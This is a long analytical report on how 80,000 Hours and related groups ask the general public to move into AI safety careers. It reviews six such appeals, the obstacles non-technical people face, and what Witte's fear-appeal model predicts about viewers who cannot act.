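# Asking the public to change careers into AI safety work

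## The career appeal and the ideas needed to judge it

A career appeal is a request that people move into full-time work on reducing the risks of artificial intelligence, or take a first step towards it. It is one kind of call to action, the part of a message in which a speaker asks the audience to do something specific. The most prominent of several organisations making career appeals about AI is 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in London. For most of its history it wrote for ambitious graduates, but since 2025 it has also addressed a lay audience of people who neither work in AI nor came looking for career advice. Most of them have no technical training and no plan to change jobs, so it is not obvious how the request might help or harm them.

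### One viewer and a list of links

Suppose a hospital administrator in Leeds who has never written code watches *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* on YouTube. 80,000 Hours released the 34-minute film in July 2025, and it has since passed ten million views. The film retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and a committee must choose between racing a Chinese rival and slowing down. Humanity goes extinct in one ending, while in the gentler one a committee of just ten people keeps control of the AI systems.

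The host, Aric Floyd, thinks events are very unlikely to follow the script exactly, but he considers the forces in it real. In the closing minutes, which Coconote has transcribed, he says that a community of people is working on the problem but that there are "not nearly enough of them". He offers help to anyone who can see where they might fit in, hopes everyone else will at least talk about the film with friends and family, and points to the links below it.

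The description under the film, reproduced in Video Highlight's *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, links to 80,000 Hours' careers pages and job board, a two-hour course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and MATS, a paid programme for people who want to enter alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). It also links to a tool that lets people in Britain or America tell their representative in 60 seconds that they care about the issue, and to advice on preparing their own household. Some months later, 80,000 Hours added an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until it is demonstrably safe.

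The administrator has come across a menu of actions, which is a call to action offering steps that range in effort from a one-minute task to a change of career.

### From selected graduates to the general public

Benjamin Todd, then a student, and William MacAskill, a philosopher, founded the charity in Oxford in 2011, after forming a discussion group and giving lectures on how to choose a career that does good. According to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, they used the name High Impact Careers for about a year. The present name is a rough count of the hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). 80,000 Hours traces it to a paper by MacAskill on "replaceability", the idea that if one person turns down a job, someone else will usually do it, so a worker adds only the difference between themselves and the next candidate.

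That idea favoured "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. The charity stressed this approach in its early years, but since about 2015 it has preferred direct work in research, advocacy and policy. Its 2023 career guide presents Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a cautionary tale about earning to give.

80,000 Hours developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The charity still considers itself part of the movement and has been one of the main ways people have joined it. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% said it was important in getting them involved.

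Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are now too close to the AI industry to restrain it, and that too many of them would accept a future run by machines. This closeness is partly visible in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, where one of the three people giving testimonials works at Google DeepMind and another at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours says that work at such companies can be very valuable, but that its effects vary widely and some of it does harm. Someone who has just watched a film about companies racing towards disaster may still be surprised to find those companies among the employers.

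Donors pay for the charity's advice, so users get it free. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has been a major funder. The charity's costs rose from about $3.2 million in 2020 to $10.4 million in 2024.

For most of this history the charity aimed its advice at a select group. An early profile on the site of Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that backed the charity in 2015, describes a guide for "talented graduates". *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours* (80,000 Hours, 2026) sets a wider but still selective target of English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are "unusually high in ability" and open to a certain impartial way of thinking about doing good. The reasoning is that if a small share of people account for most of the good that careers do, an adviser achieves more by finding those few than by helping everyone a little.

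80,000 Hours selects which applicants receive one-to-one advising. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 reports 909 applications and 284 calls in 2020, or nearly one call for every three applications. In 2024 there were 9,444 applications and 1,317 calls, about one for every seven. 80,000 Hours has since raised its bar for applicants, which cut the number of calls by roughly a fifth.

Two changes then came close together. The charity narrowed its subject, and it widened its audience.

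80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while also working on pandemics, nuclear weapons, factory farming and many other problems. In early 2025 it announced that it would focus its active effort on helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. Its staff thought that AGI was plausible by 2030, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was limited time to act before laws and norms settled. The charity would keep its older material on other causes online but do little or no new research on careers outside AI. It became independent of its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025.

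Some readers objected. One commenter on the announcement wanted a separate organisation for AI, because the old 80,000 Hours could "meet people where they were" and find a path for those who did not share its view of the future. A staff member replied that a narrower focus might lose part of the traditional audience, but weighed this against the risk of missing other audiences the charity had never reached.

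The charity mainly used film to reach them. It had already spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube channels. An internal analysis in 2025 found that the advertisements did not bring in "particularly promising users" as cheaply as the charity wanted, so it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and shifted towards making its own material, starting with video. Its stated aims for the new video team were to cause career changes, raise the status of certain ideas, and motivate people to act.

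The team launched its YouTube channel, AI in Context, in July 2025. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd wrote in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that they wanted to "invite the broader public" into a conversation that specialists had been having for years. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), a newsletter post from the same month, recommends the film even to readers who are not considering a career in the field. Floyd says "AI is now everyone's problem" when he introduces the channel on the charity's page of videos.

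80,000 Hours had been posting free books to people who signed up, more than 30,000 in 2024 alone. In May 2026 Penguin Random House published a new edition of Todd's career guide for ordinary bookshops. The charity's *Half-year update* mentions two new chapters on AI, one about the job market and one about why AI is the most pressing issue facing society.

So 80,000 Hours now addresses the general public, though it is still looking for only a few people. A footnote in its 2026 strategy explains that it sees little conflict in this because an extra reader or viewer costs it approximately nothing, so people outside the target audience are not much of a burden. That is true of the charity's budget, but the footnote leaves out any harm to those people, such as the administrator in Leeds, who may come away frightened and with nothing to do. It also leaves out the good she might do in some other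 way. Judging the appeal depends mostly on how large that harm and that good are.

### The other organisations and the jobs they have in mind

80,000 Hours mostly persuades and directs people, and other organisations help them with the next steps. BlueDot Impact runs courses for newcomers. MATS pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. The Horizon Fellowship places people with technical knowledge in American policy jobs, while Successif and High Impact Professionals work with people in mid-career. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, by contrast, is part of a political campaign. The group wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, and it needs the administrator's help as a constituent rather than as a job candidate. It built the 60-second tool that she found under the film.

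In this report, "AI safety work" means paid work meant to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. 80,000 Hours sorts it into nine kinds on its careers page.

| Kind of work | Purpose | Example job |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Find ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |
| Policy and governance | Improve decisions about AI in governments and companies | Fellow in a US congressional office |
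| Elected office | Shape the law directly | Member of a state legislature |
| Security | Prevent breaches that could lead to catastrophe | Engineer who guards a company's AI models against theft |
| Field-building | Recruit and train people for the other kinds of work | Manager of a database of job candidates |
| Operations | Keep organisations running well | Senior operations manager for a film team |
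| Communication | Spread ideas through writing and other media | Scriptwriter for videos about AI |
| Work on AI in China | Help Chinese companies and institutions make AI safe | Analyst of Chinese AI regulation |
| Big-picture research | Work out which neglected problems matter most | Researcher at Forethought, a research centre |

Three of these examples are real vacancies that someone outside the field might not expect. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, a listings site, carried the operations job and a call for freelance scriptwriters and editors. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised for someone to run its candidate database, at £112,000 to £130,000 a year in London. All three jobs were at 80,000 Hours itself, so some of the non-technical work in AI safety is recruiting for the field.

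A hospital administrator could plausibly do the operations job, so the simplest objection to the career appeal, that it can only concern programmers, is wrong. The table lists kinds of work but not numbers of openings, so it doesn't show whether she could get the job.

### What the viewer may believe about acting

Psychologists who study warnings distinguish between believing that an action would work and believing that one can do it. The administrator may hold either belief without the other.

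Response efficacy is the belief that an action would reduce the danger if someone took it. A person hearing the appeal may think that more safety researchers would make AI less dangerous, or she may suspect that the companies will keep racing regardless of what the researchers find. Both beliefs are about the research rather than about her, so she can be certain that the research matters and also certain that she will never do any.

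Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do the action themselves. Hers is probably high for the 60-second message and close to zero for MATS. For an operations job it could be high or low, depending on her circumstances as well as her talent. She may have a mortgage, children at school, or a pension she cannot afford to leave. 80,000 Hours itself lists a lack of flexibility among the good reasons not to switch.

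Collective efficacy is the belief that a group one belongs to can achieve an aim together. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) appeals to this belief. He accepts that most people cannot change jobs, but argues that the public could in aggregate matter more than the AI companies do, even though each person has only a modest effect. The administrator can accept this and still believe that her own letter alone changes nothing.

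That definition requires a person to belong to the group, and the administrator has only heard about Floyd's community of determined people. Learning that it exists might reassure her that capable people are working on the problem, but her collective efficacy rises only if she comes to count herself as a member of that community or of some other group that can act, such as British voters.

A single appeal can therefore push these beliefs in different directions. A viewer may learn from it that skilled full-time work would help a great deal, but also conclude that people like her have nothing to offer. In a podcast episode about the new book that Qureshi presents, Todd says he feels "a bit less stressed" when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best. This is believable, but Todd has worked on the question as his job for fifteen years, so his experience is weak evidence about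 people who look for a way to help and do not find one.

### Three questions about the request

It is unclear how many people in a lay audience can do what the career appeal asks. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the problem and says it has helped over 1,000 people move into such work. Both numbers are small compared with ten million views, but they don't show how fast the field can grow or how many viewers would be qualified. Even if only a handful of viewers could follow the appeal, it might still be worth making for them.

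The request can affect how listeners see the problem even if they don't change careers. A speaker who suggests that people give up their jobs over a danger shows that he takes it seriously, and some listeners may take it more seriously as a result. Others may infer that the problem belongs to experts, or that the speaker wants recruits. The administrator will draw some conclusion about her own role from what she is asked to do.

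The career appeal may leave people feeling more able to help, or less. It can be compared with a warning that makes no request. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted such a warning on X, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 150 million views in two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, recounts that a friend who covers arts and culture for a local news outlet wrote to ask about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Coxon had not called for a law or for any project to be shut down, and Forlini thought the post was more likely to create anxiety than change. That is one reporter's opinion, and she did not measure anyone's anxiety. 80,000 Hours would at least answer the friend's question by suggesting that she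 consider a new career, but it is unclear whether hearing this would leave an arts reporter better off than hearing nothing.

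## What the appeals say to people without technical skills

Forlini's friend wanted to know what to do about the apocalypse, and 80,000 Hours would give her different answers on different pages. The charity has published at least six appeals since it shifted its focus to AI. Some ask people to change careers and others are for people who can't, and they vary considerably in how much of a role they offer someone who will never write code.

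The earliest appeal is 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks*, a short article from April 2025. It argues that AI could bring explosive economic change within five years, and that this could lead to war, tyranny or loss of human control. Because fewer than 10,000 people work full time on these risks, it says, a reader who can find a suitable role should probably take it. The film of *AI 2027* came out that July. In a May 2026 interview about his book, Todd argued that people without technical skills can help; 80,000 Hours has published the transcript. Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, recommends a companion guide, *How to get into AI safety in three months*, by Matt Beard, who had advised hundreds of people for the charity. The guide is also on the charity's site. The other two appeals are the careers page, as it stood in mid-2026, and Wiblin's article of 25 November 2026 for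 people who feel powerless.

| Appeal | Addressed to | First step | Skills named | For people who stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 article | People interested in careers that do good | About 100 hours of reading and conversations | Organisation-building, government, communications, law, economics | Donate, spread clear thinking, prepare to switch later |
| *AI 2027* film and its links | Anyone on YouTube | A talk with friends and family, or a two-hour course | Alignment research | A 60-second message to a representative, an open letter, household preparation |
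| Todd's interview | Podcast listeners and book buyers | A crash course in the field | Operations, communications, policy, law, history, economics | Donate, spread ideas, build support for a pause |
| Beard's guide | People who already want such a career | About 30 minutes of reading a day | Research, policy, general management | Another job for a year or so, to build skills |
| Careers page | People with "diverse skills and experiences" | For beginners, 20 to 200 hours of learning | Team leadership, science, law, policy, operations | Donate, promote clear thinking, mobilise others, prepare to switch later |
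| Wiblin's article | Worried people who cannot change jobs | One project, begun this week | None | Seven projects, starting with candid talk among friends |

None of the six appeals asks people to quit their jobs first. Four start with study, and three of those give the time it takes in hours. The April 2025 article from 80,000 Hours says it is often possible to find a job after about 100 hours of reading and talking to people, which is two and a half weeks of full-time study. Beard suggests half an hour a day, over morning coffee or on the way to work, and at that rate 100 hours takes 200 days. Beard's own reading list takes a couple of dozen hours, or about seven weeks at the same pace. The three months in the guide's title are for people who are "efficient and driven", in the version that 80,000 Hours carries.

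80,000 Hours is more cautious on its careers page. It suggests that beginners study for 20 to 200 hours and then apply for jobs, but warns that most will need one to three years to gain relevant skills before they focus on using them. Todd allows a year or two for anyone whose first applications fail. So the shorter estimates apply to people who already have a skill that employers want, which may well include an experienced hospital administrator but excludes most students.

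The appeals are also written for different readers, which causes trouble when people move from one to another. 80,000 Hours says on its careers page that not everyone should work on AI, but adds that "most people reading this should seriously consider dropping what they're doing" to help. Wiblin writes that most people can't switch. Both statements can be true, because the careers page is for people who came looking for career advice, and the charity expects switching to be the best option for many of them. But in the film's description, as Video Highlight reproduces it, the first link under "What you can do next" leads to the charity's careers pages. The administrator in Leeds may therefore read a sentence written for ambitious graduates, and find nothing on the page to show that it wasn't meant for her.

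### Whether the field wants them

A sceptical reader might suspect that the appeals are politely telling people without technical skills that nobody needs them, and some of the field's own writing gives grounds for that suspicion. *How can average people contribute to AI safety?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the worry that anyone who is not an AI researcher or policymaker may be only a spectator. It quotes a passage by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which most people are "acutely aware of AI but powerless" and only employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military have any influence.

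80,000 Hours takes the opposite position in its April 2025 article, telling readers, "You don't need to be technical or even focus directly on AI." It asks for people who can build organisations, work in government or communicate, and for people who know about China, pandemics or international governance.

Todd gives the fullest version of the argument. He thinks people too easily equate AI risk with alignment, and so conclude that only technical researchers can help. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, he compares the coming changes to an Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which would raise many kinds of problems. Stopping a few people from using AI to seize power is mostly a matter of social science and geopolitics. Protecting against engineered pandemics requires entrepreneurs as well as engineers. If AI systems might be sentient, someone has to work out how the law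 should respond. Todd still ranks loss of control over AI among the most important and neglected risks, so technical research stays near the top of his list, alongside many other kinds of work.

The charity has also surveyed organisations it considers impactful about their worst staff shortages. Todd reports that many named operations, by which he means management, human resources, accounting, hiring and finding offices. Anyone who has worked in business, or in almost any other field, might have the skills. He mentions large shortages in communications and policy too, and thinks people without a background in AI can get into such roles within a couple of months. Todd gives no figures, and the charity chose which organisations to ask. Still, the operations tasks he lists are similar to a hospital administrator's daily work.

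So the suspicion is wrong about what the charity tells people, but closer to the truth about the routes on offer, which are easier for technical people. 80,000 Hours encourages beginners to try a round of applications straight away, "especially if you have technical skills". Young programmers can join programmes set up to train them, while generalists, meaning people who manage teams and projects and get things done, mostly have to compete for vacancies. Beard acknowledges that there are fewer fellowships for generalists and advises them to apply directly for operations jobs or start projects of their own.

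The imbalance is clearest under the film, which has by far the largest lay audience of the six. The description in Video Highlight includes no reassurance that viewers need not be technical, but it names MATS as the *AI 2027* authors' top recommendation for breaking into alignment research. The reassurance that non-technical people are welcome appears on pages for readers who have already taken some steps towards the field, so a viewer who assumes the work is for scientists and closes the tab will not see it.

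### A shortage of staff and a crowd of applicants

A second suspicion is that 80,000 Hours tells everyone they are needed and then points them towards jobs that few can get. The appeals support this suspicion more than the first. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Todd says he doesn't want to downplay the difficulty, because many of the jobs are very competitive, with a lot of applicants for each place.

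That is consistent with what he said about shortages, because employers are describing a shortage of people who meet their standard. Suppose a think tank receives 300 applications for an operations manager and finds four people it would trust with the job. It will tell a survey that it is short of operations staff, and the other 296 applicants will think it has plenty. Counting the vacancies and the people competing for them would require hiring data, but the appeals give some idea of what the standard is.

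Part of the need is for experienced people. 80,000 Hours explains on its careers page that many projects lack people who can lead teams or who have worked for years in a field that generalists find hard to pick up, such as law or a science. This favours people in mid-career over recent graduates with no specialism.

Familiarity with the field, which Beard calls "context", also counts, and it puts even experienced outsiders at a disadvantage. Most of these organisations want applicants who share the mission and have thought about the same problems, even for jobs that involve no research. According to Beard, an applicant should have an opinion on how fast AI will progress, which problems are therefore most pressing, and which organisations have a believable plan. She needn't be confident in these opinions, but she should be able to explain them, and otherwise promising professionals sometimes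 lose out because they can't. An administrator who has run three hospital departments could lose an operations job to a younger candidate who has no more technical skill and has run very little, but has followed the field's online discussions for years. This gap is also the easiest to close, since it takes only a couple of dozen hours of reading, but somebody has to tell her to do it.

Other non-technical jobs have a similar double requirement. In its review of careers in grantmaking (deciding which projects a donor should fund), 80,000 Hours welcomes experience as an investor, manager or recruiter, but warns that getting hired is hard without a strong combination of professional experience and knowledge of AI safety. Founders are even scarcer. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $2 million to people starting new AI safety nonprofits and requires no preliminary results, but it has trouble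 finding anyone to fund because a founder must explain convincingly how the work would reduce catastrophic risk.

Advisers disagree about what someone should do if she falls short of the standard. Todd recommends applying to as many jobs and fellowships as possible and seeing what comes back. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, advises people on his blog, Cold Takes, to stay out of AI jobs, if necessary, while they build skills and wait for a great fit, because rushing into a mediocre one is bad. He also warns against a "time to be a hero" attitude. The disagreement depends partly on how much time is left. If AI systems take over AI research within two years, as some of Todd's contacts think they may, a patient person could spend the whole period preparing. Todd suggests that established workers should plan for shorter timelines, since they have less to gain from further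 preparation, and that younger people should usually plan for somewhat longer ones.

The second suspicion is therefore largely right about the jobs, at least as these advisers describe them. It would be unfair to call the charity deceptive, since Todd volunteers the warning that the jobs are very competitive. But the warning comes in the middle of a long interview, where it is easy to miss. In the written summary of the interview, Qureshi uses "You don't need to be technical to help" as a heading and goes through Todd's plan for changing careers step by step. He leaves out the warning, so people who read only the summary won't see it.

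Whether this matters depends on how readers take it. Some may hear "you don't need to be technical" as a welcome, and others as a typical recruiting line. The warning about competition might put off a well-qualified administrator who underrates herself, or it might spare a less qualified one six months of rejections. Comparing the texts can establish what 80,000 Hours asked for and what it left out, but finding out how readers took it would require asking them or observing what they do.

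### Savings, time, place and credentials

Wiblin's "most people can't" covers several obstacles, and a lack of technical skill may not be the most common. A software engineer with two children and no savings may be less able to change careers than a single historian with a year's salary saved. 80,000 Hours accepts a lack of flexibility as a reason not to switch. That reason covers all such cases, though they need quite different remedies.

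Formal qualifications are probably less of an obstacle than outsiders assume. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide to entering the field published on a personal website, is for people outside the academic and company hiring pipelines. It lists programmes that pay a stipend, cover participants' costs or charge nothing. Several are for career-changers, and most state that applicants need neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. But some programmes for career-changers expect experience, including two recent additions to the map, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

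The stipends only partly reduce the need for savings. Todd mentions fellowships of three months, a year and sometimes two years. A fellow can pay the rent during the programme, but she has given up a permanent job for a temporary place with no guarantee of work afterwards. In its April 2025 article, 80,000 Hours says that if transformative AI doesn't arrive in the next five years, people who switched will have time to return to their previous path. That is plausible for a graduate or a programmer, but less so for someone who would lose her seniority and her place in a pension scheme, and who might find her old post filled.

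Changing careers takes time as well as money. Besides reading, Beard and Todd recommend talking to as many people in the field as possible, completing a portfolio project to show employers, and sending many applications. This takes several months of evenings for anyone with a full-time job, and longer for those who also look after children or parents. By October 2026, many of the programmes that cleverhack tracks had already closed applications for the coming winter, because they recruit only once or twice a year, for short periods. A person who sees the film after applications close may have to fill in an expression-of-interest form and wait.

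Beard recommends visiting a hub such as San Francisco, London or Washington, or moving to one if possible, since people learn a great deal from being around others who do the work. For a homeowner in Leeds, even London, the nearest of these, would mean expensive housing or long hours on trains, and someone in Lagos or Manila might need a visa.

In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, Todd uses Jess Whittlestone's career to show that people can become interested in a subject after they start working on it. Whittlestone was studying philosophy at Oxford and would have liked to continue, but did not see how she could have a big impact that way. After exploring several other paths, she joined the Behavioural Insights Team, which works on evidence-based policy. She then moved into AI ethics and policy, and eventually led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British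 think tank. *TIME* named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Her career is good evidence for Todd's point, and it also shows that someone can reach the top of the field from outside technical research. But she began with an Oxford education and the freedom to explore, and Todd calls hers a "very old school example", from before the field became so crowded.

### What they offer people who stay where they are

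The early appeals offer very little to people who cannot switch careers. 80,000 Hours gave them one sentence in brackets in April 2025, suggesting that they donate, spread clear thinking about the issue, or prepare to switch when an opportunity comes. The careers page has an equivalent sentence, with "mobilising others" added, in the last answer to a long list of questions.

In early 2026, the video team at 80,000 Hours released a film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing writers on AI risk, argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Announcing the film, the charity admitted that it could have made the next steps clearer in its earlier videos. This time the team built a web page to help viewers decide what to do next, depending on whether they needed more context, more skills, or knowledge of the opportunities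 available.

These categories suit someone who is moving into the field, since context leads to skills and skills lead to openings, but they are less useful to someone who isn't. One commenter on the announcement wanted the page to suggest ways to help other than a job in AI safety, such as donating and meeting people, or else to explain why learning more was crucial. This was a single comment, from a well-wisher who had not yet watched the film, but the gap is real. The administrator could spend an evening learning the context and still have no idea what to use it for.

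Todd's answer, a few months later, is more substantial. He recommends donating, and gives the example of METR, which measures how close AI systems are to doing AI research by themselves. Its staff told him that they had about 30 good projects and the capacity for one or two in the next quarter. Money would let METR hire technical people who could earn huge salaries elsewhere, and pay for the computing power its experiments need. Todd finds it "kind of amazing" that anyone can help with such a technical problem by paying someone else to work on it. For people with money to spare, a donation gets round every other obstacle, but it is less useful to people whose obstacle is a lack of savings.

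Todd's other two suggestions cost nothing. People can explain the ideas to others, even by correcting misconceptions on X, and they can help build political support for a pause of a year or two if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. He doubts that the companies would pause voluntarily.

Wiblin thinks a full-time switch is "fantastic" for anyone who can manage it, but he devotes his article to everyone else. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, he writes, but they don't yet regard it as extremely important. If they did, politicians would fear being blamed for a disaster they had failed to prevent. If AI risk became the United States' first priority, or perhaps its second or third, he thinks the American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue the technology,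 and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. China might then agree to a treaty out of self-interest. If it didn't, Wiblin thinks the United States could persuade it with technical briefings, offer it concessions, threaten it or, as a last resort, sabotage its AI projects.

Wiblin offers seven projects and asks readers to pick one and start this week. The first is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's concerns. People judge which opinions are reasonable by listening to those they trust, so he suggests looking out for acquaintances who are beginning to worry, describing how one's own thinking has changed, and sending them something to watch, such as an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* or a video from the science channel Kurzgesagt.

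The second project is to be outspoken on social media. Wiblin says someone, he doesn't know who, is paying for large numbers of automated accounts that attack AI regulation, and that journalists and officials who spend their days on X may mistake these accounts' posts for public opinion. He wants ordinary people to post their real views often enough to correct that impression. The third project is to contact elected representatives by letter, telephone and in person, because they take a constituent's personal effort very seriously.

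A person could do any of these three things from almost anywhere, without technical skill, savings or a credential. Wiblin points out to readers outside America and China that a middle-sized country could influence the rest, for instance by declaring AI self-improvement a national emergency. He argues that AI professionals can't do the social media project on their own, because "what matters is showing what ordinary people think". The administrator is qualified for that project because she works outside the field. Of everything in the six appeals, this most directly contradicts the idea that people like her aren't needed.

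The argument is weaker on how a conversation or a post becomes a national priority. Wiblin's evidence is that attitudes to AI have shifted a great deal as more people have spoken up. But AI systems also became much more capable over the same period, and he expects future accidents to cause sudden jumps in public concern, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift came from people talking. His appeal is also still partly about careers, since one benefit he sees in speaking up is that it may lead somebody else to take a full-time role, where their work "can pack a huge punch".

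Volunteering is also an option for people who want to do more than post on Reddit but not change careers. On the same day as Wiblin's article, Gates (2026) published *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, a survey of groups that organise the public around AI. Vael Gates, who founded one such group, Humans in Control, thinks that there is probably little time left to slow AI down and that too few people are acting on this. Gates also thinks grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates is a former full-time advocate and might be expected to hold this view, and the groups wrote most of the descriptions of their own work, which nobody has independently verified. But the groups are asking for volunteers, and someone who works at a hospital could help in the evenings and keep their job.

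## What theories of fear and efficacy predict

A photograph of a diseased lung may persuade one smoker to quit and another to look away, and psychologists have spent some seventy years trying to predict which will happen. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat and then recommends a way to avoid it. The 80,000 Hours film of *AI 2027* has the same structure, with half an hour of threat and a few minutes of recommendation. Theories of fear appeals therefore offer some guidance on viewers who cannot follow the recommendation, although most of the evidence for these theories comes from subjects such as condoms and vaccines.

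### How Witte's model works

The oldest of these theories treats fear as a drive, like thirst. As Shen and Dillard explain in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion* (2014), frightened people look for relief, and they adopt the speaker's advice if it relieves them. If it doesn't, they may get relief by denying the danger. In 1970 the psychologist Howard Leventhal divided the reaction into danger control, the effort to reduce the threat, and fear control, the effort to reduce the unpleasant feeling, which a person can do without becoming any safer.

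Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory (1975) focuses on what people believe. *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour* (Balla and Hagger, 2024) describes two appraisals. In the threat appraisal, a person considers how bad the harm would be, how likely it is to reach them, and what they gain by carrying on as before. In the coping appraisal, they consider whether the recommended action works and what drawbacks it would have for them. These appraisals produce protection motivation, which is much the same as an intention to act.

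Rogers and a colleague added self-efficacy to the coping appraisal in 1983, borrowing it from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Bandura's *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (1982) reports that people perform better and feel less emotional arousal after an experimenter raises their self-efficacy. If so, a request that lowers someone's self-efficacy could leave them less active and more upset.

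Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined these ideas in her 1992 extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals fail or backfire. She took four beliefs from Rogers (severity, susceptibility, response efficacy and self-efficacy) and the two kinds of control from Leventhal, and explained when each kind of control dominates.

In Witte's model, a viewer appraises the threat first. If she thinks the harm is minor or unlikely to reach her, she stops there and does nothing. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of radon, a gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988, American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but few people bothered, because most assumed their own homes had less radon than average. Likewise, someone who takes *AI 2027* for science fiction never considers whether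 she could change careers.

A viewer who does feel threatened becomes afraid, then considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she could do it. If the speaker doesn't help her answer these questions, she relies on her experience and prior beliefs, and few people have experience relevant to preventing an AI catastrophe.

As long as her sense of efficacy exceeds her sense of threat, she tries to control the danger by changing her mind, her plans or her behaviour. Once threat exceeds efficacy, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, play it down, or resent the speaker for manipulating her (reactance). According to Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, threat determines how strong her response is, and efficacy determines whether she tries to control the danger or her fear.

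Witte's "critical point" is where threat overtakes efficacy. People with very high efficacy never reach it, so a more frightening message only makes them keener to act. People with moderate efficacy become keener up to a certain level of fear and then give up. People with low efficacy give up almost at once. Making a film scarier without making its request easier should therefore lead some viewers to act more and others less.

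### Two viewers of one film

In her 1995 chapter Witte turned this comparison into a score. Researchers add up a person's efficacy ratings and subtract the threat ratings:

score = (response efficacy + self-efficacy) − (severity + susceptibility)

A positive score predicts danger control, a negative score predicts fear control, and zero is the critical point. Witte's examples use eight ratings from 1 to 7, but one rating per belief is enough to show how the rule works. The ratings below are invented.

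Suppose a software engineer and a care worker watch the film of *AI 2027*. The engineer is single and has a year's salary saved. The care worker has two children, looks after his mother, and has no savings. The film convinces them equally, and both rate the danger 6 for severity and 4 for susceptibility, a threat total of 10. Both also think full-time safety work would help, and rate it 6 for response efficacy. The engineer rates her own ability to do it 6, which makes her efficacy total 12 and her score 12 − 10 = +2. The care worker rates his ability 1, which makes his efficacy total 7 and his score 7 − 10 = −3. Witte's rule predicts that she will start looking into jobs and that he will try to stop thinking about the film.

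Now suppose that Floyd offers them a menu of actions, with evening volunteering and the 60-second message alongside the career change.

| Request | Response efficacy (both viewers) | Engineer's self-efficacy | Engineer's score | Care worker's self-efficacy | Care worker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career change | 6 | 6 | +2 | 1 | −3 |
| Evening volunteering | 5 | 6 | +1 | 4 | −1 |
| 60-second message | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

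Witte designed the rule for a single recommendation, so it is unclear how to score a menu. If people judge a menu by the item that suits them best, the menu is a clear improvement, because the care worker rises from −3 to 0 and the engineer stays at +2. But if they form an average impression of the whole list, the care worker rises only to about −1.3 and the engineer falls to +1, because the easy items make the list look less effective.

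Even on the more favorable assumption, the care worker's score only reaches the critical point. He is certain that he can send the message but doubts that it will do much. One more point of response efficacy would make his score positive, and Wiblin tries to add it by explaining why politicians take a constituent's effort seriously.

The rule also lets a high rating on one kind of efficacy make up for a low rating on the other. Witte's later work does not: in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012) say that a person's overall efficacy is high only if both kinds are high. If the lower of the two ratings is the one that matters, the care worker's best option is volunteering, where his lower rating is 4, compared with 3 for the message. A charity that followed the score would offer him the 60-second message, while one that followed the later chapter would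 try to make volunteering easier for him.

The scoring also gives an absurd result for people who expect extinction. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone gives it 7 for severity and 7 for susceptibility, a total of 14. No efficacy total can exceed 14, so the best possible score is zero. A researcher who expects doom would therefore never score as being in danger control, even if they worked sixty hours a week to prevent it.

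Witte avoids this ceiling by standardising the totals, measuring how far each person is above or below the group's average. But the average standardised score is always zero, so the rule tends to put about half of any group on each side. Participants in her two pilot studies split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. If a film raised every viewer's fear score by two points, nobody's standardised score would change. The rule can therefore suggest which viewers are likelier to turn away, but not whether a particular film has pushed most of its audience into fear control.

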